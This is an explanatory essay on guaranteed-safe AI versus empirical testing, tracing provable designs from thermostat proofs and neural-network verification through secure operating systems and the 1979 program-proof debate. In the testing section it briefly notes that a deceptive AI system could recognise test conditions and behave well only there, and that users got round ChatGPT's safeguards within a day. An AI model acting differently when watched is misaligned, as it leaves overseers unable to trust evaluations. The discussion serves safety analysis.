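# When safety research restricts itself to analyzable designs and capabilities move elsewhere

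## What is an analyzable design, and why would safety researchers insist on one?

An analyzable design is a system whose structure lets people work out, by reasoning, how it will behave in a whole class of situations. Safety researchers have several times confined their work to such designs in operating systems, in ordinary programs, and in AI alignment, which is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. In the same decades, the most capable systems mostly came from people who worked empirically, building, testing, using and correcting a system without a proof. Some of these systems are opaque, meaning that nobody can readily explain or predict their behaviour from their internal structure. The large neural networks behind today's AI are the clearest example.

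That history is relevant to how researchers should spend their effort now. Mathematical certainty about a system is attractive, but its value depends on which properties are certain and whether anyone uses the system.

### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee is a proven statement that a system has a stated property in every case its assumptions cover. It has three parts. The model describes the system and its relevant surroundings mathematically. The specification states precisely what the system must or must not do. The proof shows that anything that fits the model meets the specification. Formal verification means producing such proofs, usually with a computer checking each step.

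*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the problem in nearly the same way for AI, into a "world model", a "safety specification" and a "verifier" that issues a proof certificate others can audit. It states that the certificate holds relative to the world model. It also accepts results weaker than a full proof, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

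A thermostat is a simple example of all this. Suppose it reads its sensor once a minute and switches the heater off whenever the reading is 25 degrees or more. The specification is that, right after each check, the heater is off if the room is at 25 degrees or more. The model consists of two assumptions, that the sensor's reading equals the room's temperature and that the switch controls the heater.

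The proof goes by cases. Take any check and call the room's temperature at that moment T.

- If T is 25 or more, the reading is 25 or more as well, because the model makes them equal. The rule switches the heater off, and the heater obeys.
- If T is below 25, the specification puts no condition on the heater, so nothing can violate it.

No other case exists. Two short steps cover every temperature the room could ever have, including temperatures at which nobody has tried the thermostat.

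If the sensor sticks at 19, the heater stays on while the room warms to 25 and then to 30. The proof is still valid, but its assumption that the reading equals the temperature is now false. The specification can be wrong too. A thermostat that never turns the heater on meets this specification, but the pipes freeze. It takes inspection and judgement, not a proof, to tell whether the model fits the actual house and whether the specification captures what the people in it want.

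Engineers can make an assumption weaker, and therefore safer to rely on. If they add a second sensor and have the heater switch off when either one reads 25 or more, the proof needs only one working sensor. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if each of two redundant parts fails at a rate of at most 1 in n, and the failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of at most 1 in n². Independence is a new assumption, and it might not hold, since a damp wall could damage both sensors in the same week.

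### A network that passes 10,000 tests

Suppose a neural network runs the heater instead. A neural network is a long calculation full of adjustable numbers, called weights. In a common type, each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, replaces every negative result with zero and passes the results to the next layer. Nobody writes the weights. Training starts with random ones, runs the network on an example and measures how far the output is from the right answer. The training program then uses calculus to find which way to change each weight to shrink the error, and moves every weight slightly that way. It repeats this over a very large number of examples. Language models begin by learning to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in existing text. In post-training, as Nguyen explains in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, developers then train the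 model further on examples of instructions and on people's preferences among its answers.

The finished weights describe the calculation completely and exactly, but people can't read them like a program. In the thermostat's code, the number 25 is in one line, where anyone can find and change it. A network may behave as though it had a threshold at 25 even though that number appears nowhere in it, because the threshold results from many weights acting together. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, attributes the difficulty to what networks learn to represent. Traditional machine learning used attributes that people had defined beforehand, whereas a deep network forms its own as unlabeled points in spaces with very many dimensions.

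Proof by cases remains possible in principle. Each neuron either passes its value on or outputs zero, so the network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region it reduces to a linear formula that a person could check. But there can be far too many regions to check. The thermostat needed two cases, while a toy network with ten inputs and a single hidden layer of 100 neurons can need about 19 trillion. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit of the order of $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ regions for a network with $d$ inputs, $\ell$ layers and at most $n$ neurons in each hidden layer.

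So people test the network instead. Suppose it passes 10,000 random tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p) raised to the power 10,000. At p = 0.03% that chance is about 5%, so a tester can rule out any higher rate with 95% confidence. That may be enough for a heater, but it is still compatible with up to 300 failures per million uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester would need about three million tests without a failure.

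The figure also holds only for inputs from the same source as the tests. If the tester sampled ordinary winter days, the owner learns little about how the system will behave in a heatwave, and nothing about how it will behave when a visitor holds a lighter to the sensor. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of autonomous cars. A million miles without an intervention suggest a failure rate below one in a million miles, but only in the same operating conditions, and human drivers might drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them. Inputs chosen to cause trouble are a bigger problem. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, and users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. They add that a deceptive system could detect features peculiar to a test and behave well only there, in which case the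 number of clean tests would hardly matter.

Unlike the proof, a test of the real thermostat in a real room checks the sensor as well as the rule, so it might well have caught the sticking sensor.

### For and against restriction

The older part of the case for building only what one can analyze is that testing has limits. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed that tests can reveal the presence of bugs but never their absence. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, pairs this remark with a quality-control slogan, "you cannot test quality into a product". A random sample of test cases tends to miss rare situations, and it cannot include those that first arise after testing.

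The second reason to insist on an analyzable design is that safety is hard to add afterwards. Hoare points out that, in principle, the correctness of each line of code depends on the behaviour of every other line in the system. The thermostat proof is short because only one rule controls the heater. If twenty other routines could also switch it on, the proof would have to deal with all twenty, and it is easiest to forbid that before anyone has written them. The designers of security kernels, the small trusted cores of certain operating systems, reasoned this way in the 1970s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later made a similar argument for working out a theory of AI agents before building powerful ones.

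Dalrymple and colleagues appeal to civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and deeper theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for developing theory but a weaker one for restricting research to analyzable designs, because people kept building bridges while the theory developed, and theorists presumably learned from the collapses.

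One objection to restricting research to analyzable designs is that a guarantee protects nobody if the system it covers is not the one in use. If one home in a hundred has the proved thermostat and the rest have a network that occasionally fails, even a flawless proof prevents only about 1% of the failures that would occur if every home had the network. Better testing that halved the network's failure rate would prevent about half. The imbalance is likely to persist if the analyzable product is also less capable. It might be, because formal verification methods, in Nguyen's assessment, are hard to scale to modern architectures or work mainly where someone can state precisely what counts as correct. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this matters, and part of their claim is that systems with guarantees could plausibly stay competitive with systems without them.

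The thermostat arithmetic assumes that failures are separate events which people survive and learn from. Halving the failure rate is much less comforting when a single failure could be a catastrophe, which is the case many advocates of guarantees have in mind. But even then, a proved system that sits unused in one laboratory does nothing to stop an unproved one in another from failing. Much therefore depends on whether an analyzable design can come close enough in capability for people to choose it, or whether somebody can require them to use it. If neither happens, its ideas would help only if they carried over to the systems people do use.

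### How a guarantee can lose its support

A proof's assumptions can also fail long after it is finished. One example, which concerns the checking of neural networks, came in October 2026 from complexity theory, the study of how much computing time problems require.

Froese and colleagues showed that essentially no method can verify a network much faster than going through its regions one at a time, provided that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. Under that hypothesis, the exponent in the running time has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether any setting of $n$ true-or-false variables meets every condition on a list. Each condition offers three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and at least one of the three must hold. Trying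 every setting takes about $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis is that no method does fundamentally better, meaning that for some fixed number $c$ above zero, every algorithm needs $2^{cn}$ steps.

Nobody had proved this. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Lance Fortnow, had drafted a list of reasons for believing it about two years earlier, and published the draft after the event in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The main reasons were Gasarch's own opinion and the fact that many people had tried to find a fast method and failed, which Gasarch called "not mathematical evidence". The proofs that used the hypothesis were rigorous, but the support for the hypothesis itself looked more like a long run of tests that found no problem. Researchers knew this. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity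 Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident in the strong version of the hypothesis and some similar assumptions, but that a disproof in the near future was unlikely, a prediction that held for ten years.

Then OpenAI published an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps, times a modest factor. As n grows, that exponent falls below any fixed fraction of n, which the hypothesis had ruled out. The result came with a machine-checked proof, as Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and it also refuted the strong version of the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a second machine-checked refutation within about a day.

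Every proof of the form "if the hypothesis holds, then this problem is hard" is still valid, but it no longer gives a reason to think the problem is hard. Fortnow also warns that the failure of the hypothesis does not make its consequences false. Checking a network may be just as slow as Froese and colleagues concluded, and some of their hardness results still stand because they rest on other conjectures. A result about language models is also affected. In *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022) proved that the time for self-attention, a central operation in these models, must grow with the square of the input's length unless the strong hypothesis is false. Since the hypothesis is false, whether self-attention must take that long is an open question again.

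Repairs came quickly. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, estimated that hundreds if not thousands of bounds were affected, and showed that many still hold in slightly weaker form under a more cautious conjecture from 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$ W[1]*, collected bounds that follow from a different assumption and proved seven more. Readers could see which results needed new support because the earlier papers had named the hypothesis they used, whereas the assumptions behind an empirical track record are seldom written down so clearly.

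The result changed nothing for people with actual 3-SAT problems to solve. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version of the algorithm with the stated speed is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Szeider also read the formal statement that the computer had checked and found that it expressed the intended result, but for a somewhat weaker bound. A proof checker cannot tell whether a formal statement expresses the intended result, for the same reason that the thermostat proof could not show whether its specification was well chosen.

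For every case in which safety researchers kept to designs they could analyze, it is worth asking what they guaranteed and under which assumptions, why practitioners chose other designs, and what happened to the guarantee.

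## What happened to the provably secure operating systems?

In the 1960s, computers began to serve many people at once. This arrangement, called time-sharing, put different users' programs and data in the same memory, which made it hard to keep them apart. The US Military Airlift Command, for example, ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service but occasionally flew classified missions with the same aircraft and crews. By 1970 it wanted to keep classified and unclassified records on one computer that people without a security clearance could also use. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner recounts the thirty-year effort to build such a computer, partly from experience, having taken part in the early studies and later run one of the main projects.

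No existing system was secure enough. The military hired "tiger teams" to break into its computers, and they always seemed to succeed. Patching didn't help much, because the patches generally opened new holes.

### A kernel small enough to check

In 1972 a panel under the consultant James P. Anderson told the Air Force that it was losing $100 million a year for want of a computer that could safely hold information at several levels of secrecy. The panel proposed an $8 million research programme, built around an idea it called the reference monitor. This is a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data or a device against a list of what that program may do. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a memoir by one of the researchers, quotes the panel's three requirements. In plain words:

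- Nobody can tamper with the mechanism.
- Every access goes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

The third requirement made this an analyzable design. The panel argued that if the analysis was incomplete, nobody could know that the first two requirements held, and there was "no basis for certifying a system as secure".

Roger Schell, the Air Force major who had commissioned the study, called the software that would do this a security kernel. It would sit directly on the hardware, beneath the rest of the operating system. The appeal was that only the kernel had to be correct, because an enemy could write everything above it and still not get a secret out. MITRE, a research contractor, built a demonstration kernel of about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions, which a few people could plausibly read in full.

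### Two rules and an email

A proof also needs a specification, and two MITRE researchers, David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula, wrote the one that became standard. It assigns every user, program and file a level, such as Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and applies two rules based on those levels.

- **No reading up.** A program may read a file only if the program's level is at least as high as the file's.
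- **No writing down.** A program may write to a file only if the file's level is at least as high as the program's.

The first rule matches how offices already handled paper documents. The second deals with a danger that computers introduced. People trust an officer with a Secret clearance not to copy secrets into an open file, but a program the officer runs may be a Trojan horse, which does its visible job while quietly copying secrets elsewhere.

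Together the rules imply that information cannot flow to a lower level. Suppose information passes from file A to file B through some program P. The first rule gives level(A) ≤ level(P) and the second gives level(P) ≤ level(B), so level(A) ≤ level(B). Any longer route is a chain of such steps, so the level cannot fall along it either. The proof holds whatever P does. Schell told an Air Force audience in 1979 that a kernel which followed the model would be "penetration-proof", even against attacks its designers had never thought of. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, a history based partly on interviews, record this as typical of the confidence of the time.

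An officer at a base might read a Secret message about a convoy, then an Unclassified one from a caterer asking when to deliver lunch. The officer replies "ten o'clock." Because the mail program has been used to read Secret messages, it runs at the Secret level, and the kernel blocks the reply to the caterer's Unclassified mailbox as "writing down." The reply contains nothing secret, but the kernel checks only the levels, not the content. The officer could log out and start again at the Unclassified level, but couldn't read the convoy message there, and the convoy may determine when lunch has to arrive.

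Designers therefore added trusted processes, which are programs exempt from the second rule. One might show the officer the reply, ask for confirmation and then release it. For that program level(P) ≤ level(B) no longer holds, so the proof fails for every route through it. The proof still establishes that secrets cannot move down except through an exempt program. Whether they can move down through that program needs a separate argument, which is partly about the officer. A Trojan horse in the mail program could encode the convoy's position as spaces at the ends of lines, and the officer, seeing only "ten o'clock", would approve it. This trick was well enough known that one later kernel refused to release any text with a space at the end of a line.

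MacKenzie and Pottinger point out that a shared printer, like email, needs an exemption, because the program that manages it has to read Top Secret documents and also write to the queue for Unclassified ones.

The Naval Research Laboratory's Military Message Experiment used a system based on the Bell–LaPadula model to handle military messages. Lipner briefly reports that the system was almost unusable for email at several classification levels, and hard to use securely. Schaefer saw a similar problem at the Pentagon with an earlier system, ADEPT-50, which had a related rule. A new file took the highest classification of anything the user had opened in that session, and only people with access to all of those files could open it. Users kept creating files they could not reopen.

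The model also didn't cover every way information could leak. Suppose a Secret program and an Unclassified program can both read the same Unclassified file, and the system blocks writing while anyone is reading. The Secret program can open the file to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0, while the other program repeatedly tries to write and records whether it succeeds. Secrets leak one bit at a time, although neither program has broken either rule. Researchers called such routes covert channels and found that they could slow them down but not remove them all, because any shared resource might serve as one.

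People even disputed whether the rules captured security at all. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described "System Z", which responds to any request by lowering everything in the system to the lowest security level. Everyone can then read everything, but McLean claimed that the system still counted as secure under Bell and LaPadula's main theorem, because no program can read up or write down when all the levels are equal. MacKenzie and Pottinger say that whether this refutes the model is controversial. It at least shows how much the guarantee depended on an unstated assumption that levels would stay sensible.

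According to Schaefer, researchers stopped calling their systems "secure" and began to call them "trusted" partly because of exempt programs and covert channels. They also replaced "security kernel" with the looser "trusted computing base", meaning everything that security depends on. Schaefer thinks they lost the requirement of simplicity as a result of the change.

### The Orange Book

Verifying real kernels was slow. SRI International began designing a Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) in 1973 and wrote a 400-page formal specification, but its 1980 report suggested that PSOS might stand for "potentially secure operating system". A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35 to 40% of a kernel but never finished. The Air Force's plan to rebuild the Multics operating system around a kernel lost its funding in 1976.

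The Department of Defense then changed its approach. It would publish criteria, let computer companies build systems to meet them, and evaluate the results. The criteria came out in 1983 and became known as the Orange Book because of their orange cover. The table lists the Orange Book's classes in ascending order, with Lipner's count of the evaluations in each.

| Class | Name | What it mainly adds | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
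|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | Nothing | – |
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Users decide who may open their files | 1 |
| C2 | Controlled access protection | Individual logins, audit records, clearing of leftover data | 32 |
| B1 | Labeled security protection | Levels, with no reading up or writing down | 28 |
| B2 | Structured protection | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
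| B3 | Security domains | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | Verified design | A formal proof that the specification fits the model | 4 |

For A1, a company had to write the security policy as a formal model, write a formal specification of the system's design, and prove with approved software that the specification satisfied the model. It also had to use formal methods to search for covert channels, but it only had to show informally that the program matched the specification. Early drafts included a class A2, which extended the proof to the program itself, but the final version dropped it because the proofs would have taken too long. One early project suggested that a trained specialist could verify between two and six lines of program a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. At that rate, a kernel of 50,000 lines would take one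 person between 33 and 100 years.

Robert Boyer and J. Moore, who had built one of the main proof programs, called a proof that covered only a system's design a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann of SRI defended such proofs, arguing that a proof about the code is irrelevant if the specification is wrong, and that trying to prove things about a design is a good way to find its flaws.

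Lipner counts 76 evaluations, of which 15 were at B2 or above, including 4 at A1. These figures overstate how many operating systems passed, because they include new versions of products that had already passed and a few databases and network components. Hardly any company moved beyond B1, though government staff had expected them to and described B1 as "training wheels" for the higher classes. By the late 1980s the official slogan was "C2 by '92", a target that required neither security levels nor proofs.

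The trusted part of these systems had also grown. Honeywell's SCOMP, which in 1985 became the first system to reach A1, had a kernel of about 10,000 lines and as much trusted software outside it. Later systems were several times larger. The Orange Book still told designers to keep complexity down in the top classes, but nobody could understand the whole of these systems as a few people might have understood MITRE's 1,000 instructions.

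### Digital's VAX kernel

The most serious attempt at a commercial A1 system came from Digital Equipment Corporation, then a leading computer maker. Lipner and a colleague, Paul Karger, thought of it in 1981. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, describes what the team had built by 1990.

Their main problem was compatibility. Digital's customers ran the VMS operating system, and few would buy a kernel that could not run VMS programs. Imitating VMS on top of a kernel would have cost about as much as writing VMS had, and the imitation would have needed updating whenever VMS changed. The team instead made the kernel imitate the hardware, whose behaviour is simpler and seldom changes. Their kernel was a virtual-machine monitor, a program that makes one computer look like several. Each virtual machine had its own level and ran its own copy of VMS or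 of Digital's version of Unix. An intruder who took over a copy of VMS would control only that virtual machine, and would put at risk only the others that shared a disk with it.

The VAX processor was hard to virtualize. A few of its instructions let a program detect whether it was running on the real machine, so the team changed the processor's microcode, the built-in program that carries out each instruction. VMS also used all four of the processor's privilege levels, which left none for a kernel underneath. The team mapped two of VMS's levels onto one of the processor's and reserved the most privileged level for the kernel.

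They built the kernel in layers, each of which could call only on the layers below, so that people could understand and test it from the bottom up. They also left out features that would have complicated it. For example, they gave each virtual machine a fixed amount of memory instead of sharing memory more cleverly. The kernel still came to 48,785 executable statements.

Most of the assurance work was careful engineering. Other engineers reviewed the design and code of every change. The team ran a standard set of tests at least once a week and an additional 30-hour set every two weeks. The development machine stood in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, cut off from the company's network. Specialists were also writing the formal specification, which Karger and colleagues expected to reach about 12,400 lines. Writing it had already exposed several bugs. They thought it was valuable to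 have different people write the program and the specification "even if no proofs were ever done", and warned that a proof about the specification would not rule out mistakes in the program.

The kernel ran at 30% to 90% of the speed of ordinary VMS, depending on the work. The slowdown was real but tolerable, and on a typical day about 40 engineers and managers did their own work on the system. An earlier kernel of the same type, for IBM machines, had run at 10% to 50% of the speed of its unsecured original.

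Outside customers began testing the kernel in late 1989, and the tests went well. Digital cancelled it in 1990, before the team had completed the formal specification. Lipner, the manager responsible, judged that too few people would buy it. The computers it ran on were by then slow and expensive compared with newer models. The kernel didn't support Ethernet, the usual way to connect office computers, because the team had left this out to save time. Export controls would have hindered sales even to close NATO allies. Above all, as Lipner told MacKenzie and Pottinger, Digital was about to offer a time-sharing system "in a world that had largely moved to work stations". Some others on the project thought there were enough buyers.

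### What the proofs found, and what they missed

The LOCK project, which the US government funded from 1987, shows what this kind of work achieved. Honeywell started it, and a spin-off, Secure Computing Corporation, continued it. Government contract rules required staff to record their hours by task. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) compares the hours spent on each activity with the flaws that staff found through it in the system's handling of security levels.

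| Activity | Share of security-level flaws found | Hours | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing system specifications | 21% | 14,866 | 19% |
| Writing formal design specifications | 25% | 21,635 | 27% |
| Proving that the design fits the policy | 25% | 6,729 | 8% |
| Matching specifications to the program | 18% | 9,217 | 12% |
| Integration, testing and debugging | 11% | 27,395 | 34% |

The three formal activities, in the middle rows, found 68% of these flaws with 47% of the hours. They added 58% to the labour cost of the security-critical software. Together with the separate checks that the encryption software needed, they added 26% to the labour cost of the software as a whole. The proofs look like the most cost-effective activity in the table, but they can't be done without the formal specifications, which have their own cost. The comparison also understates the value of testing,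 because LOCK was a research project that put proof first and never systematically tested which levels could reach which. When engineers later ran such tests on LOCK's successor, they found numerous flaws in the mechanism that the proofs had addressed. Many of these were probably mistakes in the program, since the proofs covered only the design.

The successor was the Standard Mail Guard, which carried email between Secret and unclassified networks, something the officer's mail program was not allowed to do. Its software bypassed the rules about levels. The proof still held, but it showed only that the system enforced the rules except where privileged software bypassed them, and the guard's purpose was to bypass them. Smith writes that this "rendered the formal analysis irrelevant". Later versions had a policy that specified how the guard itself should behave, and the proofs became relevant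 again. So an exemption need not permanently undermine a guarantee, provided that somebody works out what the exempt program should do and proves that it does it.

For 90 days the company also tracked flaws of every kind in the guard. There were about 205, and the formal team found 39 of them (19%), although it put in a third to a half as much effort as the testers. Only 24 of the 205 involved security levels. Most of the others were ordinary faults that no proof about secrecy would reveal. LOCK had been too unreliable for serious use despite its proofs. The guard went into service around the world after engineers ran hundreds of tests on it, including a set that took more than 500 hours.

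According to *TCSEC* (Smith 2013), the notes for a conference talk, Schell disputed these figures because they looked nothing like those from other A1 projects, and he believed LOCK could not have followed the A1 process properly. Schell had no records to support this, and Smith, who had worked on LOCK, disagreed. LOCK did fall short of A1 because the team matched only part of the program to the specification. Smith expects that formal methods would have found a larger share of the flaws if the team had matched more of it. LOCK is only one project, and no other A1 project seems to have published a comparable account.

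### Why so few people bought them

The simplest explanation is that few people wanted what A1 offered. The original SCOMP sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3, and the company dropped the formal work. That estimate is better evidence of the demand for proof than the sales figure is, because A1 and B3 differ in little except proof. Banks cared about security, but they worried more about someone altering records than about someone reading them, and they had no system of clearances that matched the security levels.

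Evaluation was also slow. Blacker, a set of devices to protect a military network, got its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of examination. Companies seeking ratings complained that evaluators kept discovering new requirements, and one evaluator wrote in an online forum that "security relevant" meant anything which "the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". By the time a product passed, ordinary computers had overtaken it, so buyers asked for exemptions and bought ordinary computers instead. Sales stayed low and prices high, which discouraged other companies from trying, a pattern MacKenzie and Pottinger describe as a vicious circle.

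A third explanation is that the model suited one large computer and not a network. Blacker's designers often found it unclear what should count as a program and what as a file when whole computers were exchanging data. Most users had also stopped sharing a large computer. Military offices bought ordinary PCs, built a separate network for each level of secrecy and carried disks between the networks by hand.

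This last change seems to me the wrong thing to treat as mere bad luck.

The kernel was a way to share an expensive machine safely. Once machines were cheap, an office could buy a separate one for each security level. The Anderson panel predicted in 1972 that computers would become "effectively 'free'", though it expected people to still need shared data, as the users of the mail guard later did. Separate networks were clumsy, but they removed much of the $100 million problem without requiring a proof of security.

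The move to PCs cannot be the whole explanation, because SCOMP was on sale while time-sharing was still common. But SCOMP could not run familiar software, and Digital's kernel could but was late. No company seems to have offered an A1 system that was both compatible and up to date, so the demand for one is unknown.

Defenders of the approach blame the buyers, who they say needed this security and never paid for it. There is evidence for that. One of MacKenzie and Pottinger's interviewees recalled government requests that implied strong security requirements, which officials then "waived, watered down". Schaefer remembers clients who would not believe that a tiger team had broken into their system until they watched it happen, and some who then decided that nobody would really do such a thing. People who think like this will spend too little on security, so low sales do not prove that the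 need was small. The argument is weaker for banks, which needed something else. It also does not address the email problem, since a buyer who paid in full would still have needed exempt programs.

### What survived, and how it fared

In 2014 one descendant of SCOMP was still on sale, which Lipner calls the only survivor of the high-security products. The mail guard was reportedly still in some military command centres around 2007. Individual ideas lasted better than whole products. Secure Computing built a commercial firewall around LOCK's second mechanism, type enforcement, which limits each program to certain kinds of data whatever its user's clearance. Versions of Linux and Solaris offer compulsory access rules, mainly for specialized government work. The logins, audit records and file permissions of class C2 are now ordinary, though Lipner doubts whether the Orange Book deserves the credit.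 Proof of the program code itself, which A1 had put off, came later with a small kernel named seL4.

An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book at the end of the 1990s. Around the same time, independent researchers began to publish security holes in commercial products, and evaluated products did no better under attack than the rest. Nearly all the evaluated products had passed at levels that required documents and tests but no proof, so their record is evidence against that kind of evaluation but provides little evidence about A1. The evidence on the top classes is mostly anecdotal. Schell said that a properly evaluated system should never need a security patch, and joined others in citing a Multics system that had run for 20 years without one. Smith, who had used Multics systems that did receive fixes, replied that nobody had shown that this one stayed secure.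 Multics was in any case a B2 system, with no proof of its design. In 2014 the American branch of the Common Criteria decided that evaluating whole operating systems did not improve security enough to justify the cost, and limited itself to testing specified features.

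## How did ordinary software become reliable without proof?

Most programmers worked on payroll systems, compilers or telephone exchange software rather than security kernels. In the 1970s, many computer scientists doubted that such programs could grow much larger safely. By crude estimates, a professionally written program is delivered with one to ten errors per thousand lines, any of which might in principle upset the whole system. At that rate, a program of ten million lines contains 10,000 to 100,000 errors. In 1996, Hoare thought it had been reasonable to predict that unreliability would severely limit the size of software. People had also given dire warnings about programs in hospitals, aircraft and nuclear power stations.

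The warnings set off a large research effort, part of which aimed to prove programs correct mathematically. Hoare had supplied one of the foundations for this in 1969. In his method, the programmer attaches assertions, statements that must be true whenever execution reaches them, to points in the program. The proof shows that for each stretch of code between two assertions, if the first is true, the second will be true once the code has run.

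### The dispute of 1979

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that this effort was bound to fail. A published mathematical proof leaves out most of the formal steps and may be wrong. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. De Millo and colleagues thought theorems become trustworthy because other mathematicians retell the proofs, generalize them and use them in their own work, which exposes errors. Program proofs don't get this treatment because they are too long and dull. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into a verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof that nobody will read, so people can only take the result on faith.

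De Millo and colleagues also denied that proofs of small, tidy algorithms would lead to proofs of real systems. The payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Specifications like that change daily, and there was no reason to expect a proof to survive a change to a single line. Designers who believe that a program cannot fail also tend to remove its safety margins, so when it does fail, it fails badly. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, had made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected every program to have a proof. De Millo and colleagues wanted programmers to aim for reliability, as engineers do, rather than perfection.

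Edsger Dijkstra had already attacked an earlier version of the paper. In *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*, he complained mainly that critics of verification took the longest and ugliest proofs as typical, when researchers were in fact exchanging short and elegant ones. Most readers of the 1979 version seem to have liked it. Of the eleven letters the journal printed that November, nine broadly supported it, including those of Pomerantz and Glazer (1979), in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. The other two came from Leslie Lamport, who compared an unproved program to a mathematical conjecture, and from W. D. Maurer of George Washington University.

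De Millo and colleagues had joked that anyone who ran into the hall to tell people about a program proof would become an outcast. Maurer replied with a true story. A colleague could not work out why a program that sorted 100 numbers ever finished. The program compares two neighbouring numbers. If they are in order, it moves one place to the right. Otherwise it swaps them and moves back one place, unless it is already at the start, in which case it moves right. It stops when it reaches the end. Because it moves in both directions, it might conceivably run for ever. Maurer left, thought of the answer about a mile down the interstate, and drove back to explain it.

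Let I be the program's position and U the number of pairs, neighbouring or not, that are in the wrong order. Maurer's answer was to watch the quantity 2U − I + 99. It can never be negative at a comparison, because U is at least 0 and I is at most 99. Each comparison has one of three outcomes:

| Outcome | Change in U | Change in I | Change in 2U − I + 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order, move right | 0 | +1 | −1 |
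| Swap at the start, move right | −1 | +1 | −3 |
| Swap elsewhere, step back | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A whole number that falls every time and cannot go below zero must eventually stop falling, so the program must finish. A list of 100 numbers has 4,950 pairs, so the quantity starts at 9,998 or less. No list therefore needs more than 9,999 comparisons.

De Millo and colleagues answered that the sorting example supported them, because people enjoy thinking about a short sorting program but nobody would think for long about a routine that prints reports in an accounting package. Maurer had a better reply to the complaint that nobody would read proofs of programs, which was that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either. People trust the compiler, and they could come to trust a program that checks proofs.

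This deals with unreadable proofs, but not with the cost of proofs or with wrong specifications. Maurer offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program correct for about $10,000, but admitted that the proof was not worth the money. He also agreed that no proof could detect a wrong specification. Richard Hill, a practitioner whose letter supported the critics, thought wrong specifications were the more expensive problem, and cited a survey of 69 organizations. Multiplied out, the survey's percentages imply that emergency fixes and routine debugging took about 8% of staff time, while improvements that users had requested took about 19%.

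In 1979, the critics were right about practice when they pointed out that nobody had yet verified a working system and that no objective evidence showed proof raised confidence more than ordinary testing did. They had much less support for their claim that verification was bound to fail, and its later successes count against that claim. In a later comment on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport said the critics had made excellent observations but had set sensible engineering against a view that only the most naive advocates of verification held. He conceded that there had been quite a few such advocates.

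### Hoare's figures

By 1996 the feared collapse had not happened. Telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines of code that programmers updated thousands of times a year. Hoare also cited a count by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in which software errors explained only "ten or so" of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers. Most of these came from a couple of cases in which cancer patients received wrong doses of radiation. The best-known machine to give such doses was the Therac-25. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which it gave massive overdoses.

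Hoare's total of ten deaths depends on how blame is assigned. During the 1991 Gulf War, an Iraqi missile killed 28 people in a barracks at Dhahran because the clock of the Patriot defence system had drifted by about a third of a second. Tel Aviv University's *Software Horror Stories* lists this as a software flaw, and including it would nearly quadruple Hoare's total. But the specification called for 14 hours of continuous running against aircraft, and the system had been on for about 100 hours and was facing a much faster missile. One could fairly say that the program met its specification and the specification was wrong. In another case, a jury divided the blame. After an airliner hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, killing 159 people, the jury held the maker of the flight-management system 17% responsible, according to eWeek.

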